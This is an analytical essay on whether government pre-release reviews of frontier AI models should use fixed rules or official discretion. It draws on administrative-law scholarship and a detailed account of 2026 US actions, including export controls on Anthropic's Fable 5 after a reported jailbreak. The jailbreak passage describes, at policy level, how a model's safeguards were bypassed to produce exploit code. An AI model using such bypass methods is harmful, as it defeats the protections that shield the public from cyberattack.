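# Rules versus discretion in government approval of frontier AI model releases

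## What a release review decides, and what rules and discretion mean

A release review is a government's examination of an artificial intelligence model before its developer makes it available. Governments aim these reviews at frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, because they are the most likely to give someone serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Whoever designs a review must choose whether the agency will apply criteria published before it receives a model or use its judgement on each one. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades over the same choice in regulating pilots, broadcasters, banks and drugs, and most of the vocabulary in the AI debate comes from their work.

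### Approval beforehand and penalties afterwards

A government can review a model without having the power to stop its release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), set up a voluntary review, although the Center for American Progress argues that the government's other steps that year add up to "a de facto licensing regime".

A government has an approval power when it can forbid a release until it consents. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license AI models much as the United States certifies aircraft, says that under such a system a firm cannot legally market a product, and sometimes cannot even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Under American drug law, for example, a company runs laboratory studies and clinical trials, submits all the results to the Food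 and Drug Administration (FDA), and cannot sell the drug unless an FDA team approves it, a decision that takes 6 to 10 months.

When regulators rely on penalties after release, a developer can release a model when it likes but is held responsible later for any harm or breach. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists fines, lawsuits and orders to withdraw a system as measures of this kind. Measures that apply beforehand include licences, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and compulsory insurance. Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to need a mixture. A bipartisan bill in Congress would rely partly on penalties. A developer who failed to report a hazard would owe $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

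If the agency does nothing, a product stays off the market under an approval power but stays on it under a penalty. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug without testing it for toxicity, and the liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments, and that more than 100 people had died by the time they had recovered the remaining 234 gallons. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. The inspectors could collect the bottles, but nobody can collect the copies of an AI model once its developer has published its weights, the file of numbers that determines how the model behaves.

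A middle arrangement lets the government block a particular model but does not otherwise require its approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) compares three federal proposals. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release.

### Rules, standards and discretion

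A rule is a criterion whose content is fixed before a case arises, while the content of a standard is settled only when it is applied. For example, a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Schuett and colleagues, who give this example, call standards "principles". The drafters of a rule do the hard thinking, whereas a standard leaves the driver or developer to work out what it requires, and the regulator decides later whether their answer was good enough.

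Most real criteria fall somewhere between a rule and a standard. "Unreasonable risk" is plainly a standard, and a list of factors for officials to consider brings it closer to a rule, though perhaps only a little. Colin Diver observed in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), a law article on how precisely agencies should word their policies, that such lists clarify little when the meaning and weight of each factor are unstated. Adding weights and a cut-off would turn the standard into a rule. Adding an exception for deserving cases to a numerical limit moves it back toward a standard, because "deserving" is vague. Schuett and colleagues advise policymakers to choose a point on this scale separately for each requirement, and to expect the right point to change as knowledge improves.

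Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among outcomes that the law permits. It tends to grow as the law's wording gets vaguer, but not always. An official who may waive a numerical limit at will has wide discretion even though the rule is very precise. A vague phrase may leave an official almost no room if everyone concerned already reads it the same way. Diver imagines an aviation community in which "unreasonable risk of accident" has come to mean "older than 60", so that the phrase works exactly like an age limit.

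### Diver's three tests and the two kinds of error

Diver's article gives three tests that a rulemaker should apply when wording a criterion. A criterion is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that the relevant community accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to concrete situations without excessive difficulty or effort. It is congruent if its content produces the behaviour the policy was meant to produce.

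His illustration starts from a 1959 American regulation that made airline pilots retire at 60. Suppose the purpose is to ground a pilot once the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. The regulator could forbid anyone to fly after their sixtieth birthday, or forbid anyone to fly who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". It could also publish tables that disqualify certain combinations of factors such as age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure and eyesight. The birthday wording is perfectly transparent and quick to apply, but it grounds many healthy pilots and probably leaves some dangerous younger ones in the air. The unreasonable-risk wording looks faithful to the purpose, but two inspectors may read it quite differently. The tables are objective and might sort pilots accurately, but using them takes a great deal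 of work.

Diver sketched an experiment to measure the three qualities, in which a sample of the people subject to a criterion would apply it to hypothetical cases. Their agreement with one another would measure transparency, their agreement with the rulemaker's intended answers would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. He considered these measures expensive proxies at best. They are still useful as definitions, because they show that people can agree unanimously on an answer the rulemaker did not intend.

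A criterion is over-inclusive if it catches cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive if it misses cases within it. The birthday wording is both. In a release review, these faults lead the government to refuse models it should have approved (false refusals) or approve models it should have refused (false approvals).

The sources disagree about how far vague wording avoids these faults. Schuett and colleagues write that rules are often over- or under-inclusive and that principles usually are not. Diver is more critical of vague wording, and his view seems more convincing. A standard can match its purpose on paper and still produce wrong decisions because the people who apply it misread it. In his terms, greater transparency may replace errors of misapplication with errors of misspecification. If what matters is the number and seriousness of wrong decisions, a standard has to be judged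 by how well officials apply it, even when its wording matches its purpose.

### Six decisions inside one review

A release review contains at least six separate decisions, and its designer can fix any of them in advance or leave it open. Asking whether the review as a whole should use rules or discretion is therefore too coarse.

| Decision | Fixed in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the review covers | Models trained with more than a stated number of operations | Models that an official designates as "advanced" |
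| What reviewers test | A published protocol | Whatever tests the reviewers think useful |
| What counts as passing | A score below a stated limit | Benefits that outweigh the risks |
| How long the review takes | 60 days, after which silence means consent | Until the agency is satisfied |
| What remedy follows a failure | A set fine per violation | Any order the agency thinks necessary |
| Who can depart from the criteria | Nobody, or one named officer on stated grounds | Any official who sees good cause |

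Bills already combine rules and discretion. The July 2026 text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, defined the frontier models it covered as those whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A Commerce Department official could raise that number by regulation but could not lower it. The same text left adequate safety largely to judgement. A developer's precautions had to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of each. Private verification organisations would propose their own tests, and the official would license the organisations whose plans seemed adequate. As a remedy, the Commerce Department could issue emergency orders suspending a model's deployment, according to *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*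 (Whitford, 2026).

The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats, would instead let an official decide which AI it covers. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the head of a new department would define which AI counts as "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology changed. The bill is more specific about penalties, which include 20-year prison sentences for the worst offenders.

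A statute can include a numerical threshold and still leave room for discretion. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counted a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. But the risk also had to be "foreseeable and material", and no threshold defines when a risk meets that test.

Testing can also fall between rules and discretion. *Certified Safe* proposes that, while a model is still in training, the regulator should write a list of specific requirements for that model and the developer should plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer would then know the criteria before the final tests, but not before starting the project. The next model might face a different list.

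Drug law shows how much the time limit on a review can matter. The 1938 statute gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly abroad.

The designer can set each of the six decisions separately, but discretion in one can weaken a rule in another. A published pass mark constrains an official very little if the same official chooses the test, can prolong the review indefinitely, or can waive the result. Anyone assessing a scheme that advertises fixed criteria should therefore look first at the decision that leaves officials the most discretion.

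### A biological-weapons criterion written three ways

Take the third decision, what counts as passing, and suppose that a legislature wants to keep models from helping people make biological weapons. It might write any of the following (the score is invented for illustration):

- No developer may release a model that answers more than 60 per cent of the questions in a named virology test correctly.
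- No developer may release a model that would give material help to a novice in making a biological weapon.
- No developer may release a model unless the agency finds that the release is in the public interest.

The test-score wording lets a developer predict the outcome almost perfectly. Its staff can run the test months ahead and change their plans if the model is heading for 65. The official can only check that they ran the test honestly. The official must approve a model that scores 55 even if it has just coached students through a worrying laboratory procedure, and must block one that scores 62 even if its developer has built excellent safeguards around it. In Diver's terms, the wording is transparent and accessible, and its congruence depends entirely on how closely the score tracks the danger.

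Under a standard such as "material help to a novice", a developer can predict that a model that knows no biology will pass and that one that walks a beginner through every step will fail. For models in between, the developer has to guess how much help is material, what it is compared with, and how little a novice knows. It could run a trial in which some beginners use the model and others use only a search engine, but it could not be sure that the official would draw the same conclusion from the results. Drafters can reduce the uncertainty by specifying the comparison. The FRONTIER Act's July text did so by referring to "assistance that is not publicly available", which excludes help a novice could get from public sources. The official can weigh the trial, the safeguards and expert opinion together, but cannot refuse a model because it might put translators out of work, since that has nothing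 to do with weapons.

Under "the public interest" he can. He can also approve a model that does help novices, on the ground that the armed forces need it. The wording no longer confines the official to biology, so a developer who wants to predict the outcome has to look at past decisions and current political priorities instead of the text. Courts have sometimes found this much discretion excessive. Diver opens his article with a state judge in Oregon who barred a liquor board from refusing any more licence applications until it had adopted written rules to clarify its "public interest" standard.

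Diver gives two reasons why licensing criteria nevertheless tend to be vaguer than outright prohibitions. A licence requires a prediction about future conduct, often about something as large and complicated as a new competitor's effect on a market. Such cases are also fairly rare, so an agency saves less by making each one quick to decide. He expects precise wording where small cases arrive in large numbers, as with driving licences. Frontier models are few and the stakes in each are high, so on his analysis drafters will care more about congruence than transparency. His analysis alone does not settle whether they can trust an agency to supply that congruence.

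### General regulations and single cases

An agency also has to choose how to make policy. It can issue a general regulation that applies to every developer from then on, or it can decide a single case, such as one application or an order against one company, and use its reasons to guide later cases. Lawyers call the first method rulemaking and the second adjudication. American agencies can generally use either.

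The FRONTIER Act contained both rules and discretion. Its July text required the Commerce Department to make regulations through notice and comment (5 U.S.C. § 553), in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final text. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes this power as "narrow" and lists three such rulemakings, each with a deadline of 180 days. The emergency order to suspend a deployment, by contrast, is a decision about one model.

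This choice is separate from the one between rules and standards, though the two are easily confused. A general regulation may contain only a standard, such as "no material help to a novice", which could go through the whole notice-and-comment procedure and remain just as vague. An agency could also announce a precise test in a single case. It might refuse one model because the model doubled beginners' success rate in a laboratory trial, then apply the same threshold to every developer.

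Rulemaking and adjudication differ, though, in who bears the uncertainty. In a rulemaking, all the developers see the proposal and can object before any of them has a model at stake. In adjudication, the first applicant learns the policy when the agency rules against it, and its competitors learn it from the agency's reasons, if it publishes them. But a regulation costs more to make. Diver counts the expense of gathering information about its probable effects and of getting the participants to agree, both of which usually rise with the regulation's precision. He adds the losses that accumulate while the agency amends a mistaken regulation. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a new coverage threshold could not take effect until at least 180 days after its final publication.

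The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, has generally favoured precision. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was settling some registration questions through letters to individual companies, to state its policies as rules "to the maximum feasible extent". It made similar recommendations to agencies that handled immigration, parole, foreign workers and banks. All these agencies already had policies of some kind, which experienced applicants could often work out from previous cases. ACUS wanted the agencies to write those policies down so that newcomers could read them too.

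## How the United States reviewed releases in 2026

Federal officials reviewed several frontier models in 2026 and made one company withdraw two of them. They did this with very little of the written policy that ACUS recommends. An executive order, a few official letters and some congressional testimony document part of what they did. Accounts of the rest come from the companies' statements and from press reports citing unnamed people, some of whom contradict one another.

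### Voluntary testing and a cancelled order

On May 5 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and had since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes terms that let CAISI evaluate models before their public release and continue studying them afterwards. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models can do without them. By May CAISI had completed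 more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

NIST calls the improvements that follow from this testing voluntary, and mentions neither a passing score nor any power to hold back a model's release. Outsiders may now learn less about the results. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models.

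The White House planned to add a more formal process in May. It invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an executive order on May 21, then canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) also relays an unnamed official's claim that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned the president that morning and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly told Trump that people in the industry worried voluntary review would turn into licensing.

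A leaked draft of the order disclaimed mandatory licensing and would have let developers volunteer a model for review during a 90-day window before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but acknowledged that participating labs would ship later than others. They also doubted whether CAISI had the staff and resources to conduct the reviews. Developers had recently released six models in three months, so several could have been waiting for review at once.

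### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The text was almost the same as the leaked draft, but it shortened the review period from 90 days to 30, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a LessWrong post. The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) describes the 90-day version as mandatory, but review was voluntary in the draft that Frazier and Rozenshtein quote.

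The White House order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because only cyber capabilities count, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

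Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with the trusted partners, though accounts of the order often describe this period as the 30 days before release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else does.

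The order's best-known sentence is a disclaimer that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 40 days.

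The NSA director's threshold is a secret rule. It can still restrain the officials who apply it if someone with access checks that they follow it, but it does little to help developers plan. In Diver's terms, it is not accessible. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide who learns how the rule works. The LessWrong post adds that most staff at the labs have no security clearance. The threshold determines only which models the government would like to see. The order contains no criterion for what a model must do, or fail to do, before its developer should release it.

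### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released two models on June 9, while agencies were still working on the framework. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it for cyber defence. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

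At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that, "until further notice", it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The restriction applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

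This was an is-informed letter, a private notice by which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence. The department has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia, but the law firm HSF Kramer says the department had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted every foreign national and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models made possible. It calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

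The accounts of how much warning Anthropic received are anonymous. A source at the company told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the newer model, which would still mean less than a day's warning.

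Lutnick wrote the letter, but it is less clear who made the decision. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part in the calls with Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, confirmed to a House committee that there was no formal review by other departments, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but that they need not sign off on an is-informed letter, so Commerce could impose the licence requirement alone.

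### Competing explanations

Sacks gave the fullest public explanation the next day in a post on X, which Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarises. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. He said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration imposed the controls reluctantly.

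Anonymous officials added other details. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the partner was Amazon, and that a White House official told Politico the government had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gave a second motive, the concern that China might gain access to the model and possibly copy it by distillation, training a model of its own on Fable's answers. Another official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough, given the expectations set before the launch. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the official also claimed that Anthropic had said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the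 company denied that there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch within 15 minutes.

In a statement on June 12, Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling models for faults of this size would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It still wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

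Anthropic's later account is somewhat less favourable to the company. After reviewing Amazon's report, it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had not only found a vulnerability but also written code demonstrating how to exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. These are a company's tests of its own product, but they are specific, and officials have answered only in general terms. Kessler testified that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

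The explanations imply different criteria. If the jailbreak was the reason, a developer can avoid a similar letter by making its safeguards harder to bypass. If officials were worried about China, the developer needs to control who can use the model. If they were reacting to Anthropic's attitude, it needs to respond when officials call and agree to what they ask. The jailbreak also doesn't explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was never generally released.

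### How the controls ended

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican Members of Congress asked Lutnick for much of what a written policy would have contained (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the requirement, how long that would take, and who would decide. They requested an answer by June 26.

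On that day Lutnick instead wrote to Anthropic, partly relaxing the controls. The company could restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. He had determined that appropriate safeguards against "diversion risks" were in place, and he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he did not elaborate. He reserved the right to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed, and to alter the list "at any time".

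Lutnick withdrew all the June 12 controls on June 30. He cited his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, in a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on July 1, which fits the jailbreak explanation better than the one about China.

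According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly made the recall necessary. But CAISI may have judged the safeguards as a whole, while Lutnick acted on a single flaw in them.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, dedicated staff and a large allocation of computing power for testing. The public record does not show whether officials made any of these promises a condition of lifting the controls. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity because governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". The scale would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack,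 and how easily they could find it. This would be clearer than the letter, but Diver's complaint about lists of factors applies to it until someone sets weights and a cut-off.

Anthropic never asked a court to review the order. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic chose to cooperate, and suggests that other companies may get quicker results that way too. One customer, a legal technology company called Legion, sued to challenge the order on June 23 after its Canadian staff lost access.

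### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the request to one unnamed source and calls it the government's first such request to an American company before a launch.

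OpenAI confirmed the request on June 26. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". The preview had about 20 partners. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement a long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. The post says only that OpenAI had told the government about the partners' participation, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a more active role for officials. According to Quartz (2026), he told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

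OpenAI's own safety policy did contain a written criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, fell below the policy's "Critical" level for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. Still, OpenAI did not treat this threshold as decisive. It said that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used", and gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing the model in phases.

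According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The administration has not published what it tested or why it was satisfied. The Center argues that OpenAI agreed to the limits with Anthropic's treatment in mind, which is plausible, though OpenAI has not said so. Kessler later made the threat fairly explicit when he told Congress that any company straying from the order's pathway now knows his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread. He said this after OpenAI had complied, so it is better evidence of the next developer's position than of why OpenAI agreed.

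The table sets Order 14409 and the two interventions against the six decisions in a release review.

| Decision | Order 14409 as written | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models the review covers | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Two models named in a letter | One model series, by request |
| What reviewers test | Classified benchmark | Amazon's findings, then the safeguards | Not public |
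| What counts as passing | Not stated | Lutnick's judgement of "diversion risks" | Not public |
| How long it takes | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | "Until further notice"; 18 days in practice | No stated limit; 12 days from preview to reported clearance |
| What remedy follows | None | Licence requirement backed by penalties | Access for about 20 partners only |
| Who can depart from the criteria | Developers need not take part | Lutnick, who could change the list at any time | Officials, reportedly customer by customer |

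The classified threshold is the only criterion in the table that officials had to set in advance, and they had until August to do so. OpenAI heard the government's concerns before its launch, while Anthropic heard them three days after its own. But Anthropic received a formal letter, which a court could in principle review. OpenAI received only a request and accepted it, which makes it hard to appeal.

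### The unpublished framework

The framework required by Order 14409 could have filled many of these gaps. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" at the start of August but would not disclose its contents. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on August 4. According to three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies.

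In the most substantial leak, three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it would concentrate on the leading American developers' best models and exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that open models did not yet match the top American ones. If so, the exemption might make little difference at first. It would still fit poorly with the order, which defines covered models by what they can do and does not mention how developers distribute them. An open model that crossed the cyber threshold would escape review, although its developer could never recall it.

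More than 25 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. The Next Web reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings, and that the coalition fears secrecy will entrench the largest labs. Officials might not have briefed open-source developers because the framework reportedly exempts them, but those developers cannot confirm this without seeing the text.

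The administration has not publicly defended the secrecy. The Next Web suggests the administration's best argument would be that publishing a framework shows attackers what the government checks and what it misses. This is a good reason to withhold test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold, but a much weaker reason to withhold the time limits, the grounds for a decision or the name of the official who makes it, because these are of almost no use to an attacker.

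The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the framework and the legal authority behind it under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued to enforce the request. In September the government produced 132 pages, nearly all redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that they showed little except that Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel said that the lawsuit would continue and that she expected to agree soon on a schedule for releasing more documents. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from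 sharing models with foreign governments.

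## The case for fixed written criteria

In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, an American Enterprise Institute article, John Bailey (2026) called the government's handling of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 "vibe policymaking". He meant that officials had reacted deal by deal, with no clear standard, public explanation or predictable process. Like Anthropic, he pointed out that weaker public models shared the flaw that Amazon reportedly found. He argued that without a shared understanding of risk, officials cannot tell a new danger from an old one in a more powerful model, and will struggle to explain why they restricted one model but left similar capabilities available elsewhere.

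Bailey favours fixed criteria but opposes giving the government power to approve releases. He wants developers to give agencies regular access to models before release, and he wants agencies to settle in advance who decides, on what evidence, with what notice, and what a developer can do about a decision it thinks is wrong. The older arguments for rules are about how officials should use whatever power they have.

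### Why officials should bind themselves

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, made the classic case in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He focused on decisions that courts seldom examine, such as whether the police make an arrest or a parole board releases a prisoner. He thought the worst and most frequent injustice in government occurred in these decisions, because officials had little to guide them and favouritism or emotion could easily affect the result.

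Davis accepted that officials need some discretion to fit their decisions to individual cases, but he wanted agencies to confine unnecessary discretion by making rules. He didn't expect much help from legislatures, which often pass vague statutes because they lack the time or knowledge to write better ones. He therefore thought that an agency whose statute sets only a vague standard, such as "the public interest", should start defining it as early as possible. If the agency doesn't know enough to generalise, it can publish its answer to one hypothetical case, then add others as it learns.

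This suggestion would suit release reviews well. The Commerce Department could describe a hypothetical new model with a jailbreak that lets users obtain working exploit code, note that older public models can produce the same code, and state whether it would restrict the new model. This would take a few pages, and Anthropic would have learned more from them in May than from any document the government had published.

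Antonin Scalia, then a justice of the US Supreme Court, defended general rules for judges in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989), partly because people subject to the law want like cases to be decided alike and need to know what the law requires. He recalled a story that the emperor Nero posted his edicts high on columns, where people could hardly read them. Developers without security clearances have a similar problem because the threshold in Order 14409 is classified, although the order attaches no penalty to crossing it.

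He also argues that rules both constrain and protect judges. A judge who announces a general rule in one case has to follow it in the next, even if he would prefer the other side to win. He can also point to the rule when he has to make an unpopular decision. An official reviewing AI models probably needs this protection more than a federal judge does, since judges have life tenure while a president can dismiss a commerce secretary. With a published pass mark, the official can point to the score to justify refusing the flagship model of a company the president likes, or approving one from a company the president dislikes.

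Scalia conceded that every general rule fits some cases badly, and that judges would always have to decide some cases by weighing all the circumstances. But he wanted them to extend rules as far as the subject allowed. It is harder to tell how far that is for frontier AI than for most of the law he discussed, because judges usually have many earlier cases from which to build a rule, and an agency reviewing frontier models has only a few.

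### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between the two largely as a matter of when to pay for information. Rules usually cost more to create because the hard thinking is done in advance, while standards usually cost more to interpret and apply because that thinking is left until later. The government pays to write a rule once and saves money each time someone uses it, so a rule is more attractive when the same situation comes up often.

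Frazier and Rozenshtein counted six releases in three months, a rate of 24 a year. In this example, whose costs are invented, a test with a pass mark costs $12 million to develop and a standard forbidding "unreasonable risk" costs $1 million. Applying the test to one model costs the developer and agency $0.2 million between them. Applying the standard costs them $1.2 million, because the developer's lawyers and scientists have to build an argument and the agency's staff have to assess it.

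| Illustrative year | Test and pass mark | "Unreasonable risk" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 similar releases | $13.2 million | $8.2 million |
| 24 similar releases | $16.8 million | $29.8 million |
| 24 releases, each needing a $2 million revision of the test | $64.8 million | $29.8 million |

The test costs $11 million more to write and saves $1 million per release, so it breaks even at 11 similar releases. After 24 releases, it saves a net $13 million.

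The result changes if the releases differ. One model might control a computer, the next might design proteins, and another might work in a team of a hundred copies. If the agency has to revise its test for each new kind of model at $2 million a time, the rule stays cheaper than the standard through six revisions and becomes more expensive at the seventh. If all 24 models need a revision, the rule costs more than twice as much as the standard. The agency could save the money by not revising the test, but it would then be applying a test designed for a different kind of model.

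The comparison also depends on whether officials publish the reasons for their decisions under the standard and follow them in later cases. If they do, the standard gradually becomes a rule, and the agency has paid to work out only the situations that arose. This would reduce the standard's $29.8 million cost if the 24 releases were similar. It would help much less with dissimilar releases, because officials could reuse little of their earlier reasoning.

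The administrative costs are small compared with the cost of a serious mistake. If one false approval did $1 billion of damage, raising the yearly chance of one by 1.3 percentage points would cancel the rule's $13 million saving. It isn't obvious which approach would produce more mistakes. An ill-fitting test produces errors, but Kaplow pointed out that people are also more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A developer can check a published test before it trains a model and design the model to pass. Under a standard, it may not learn the agency's view until after it has made the important decisions.

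Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. Diver's tables of age, experience and blood pressure are a rule, but a much less crude one than the age limit for pilots. Critics often call rules crude because they have simple ones like the age limit in mind. A fair comparison would set a detailed rule against equally careful judgement, or a crude rule against an official's quick impression.

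Private information may strengthen the case for rules. Usually only the developer knows what a safeguard would cost it. Under a standard, it can exaggerate that cost to the official deciding what is reasonable. It can also exaggerate when an agency is drafting a rule, but competitors can comment on the draft too, and some may have an interest in contradicting the developer.

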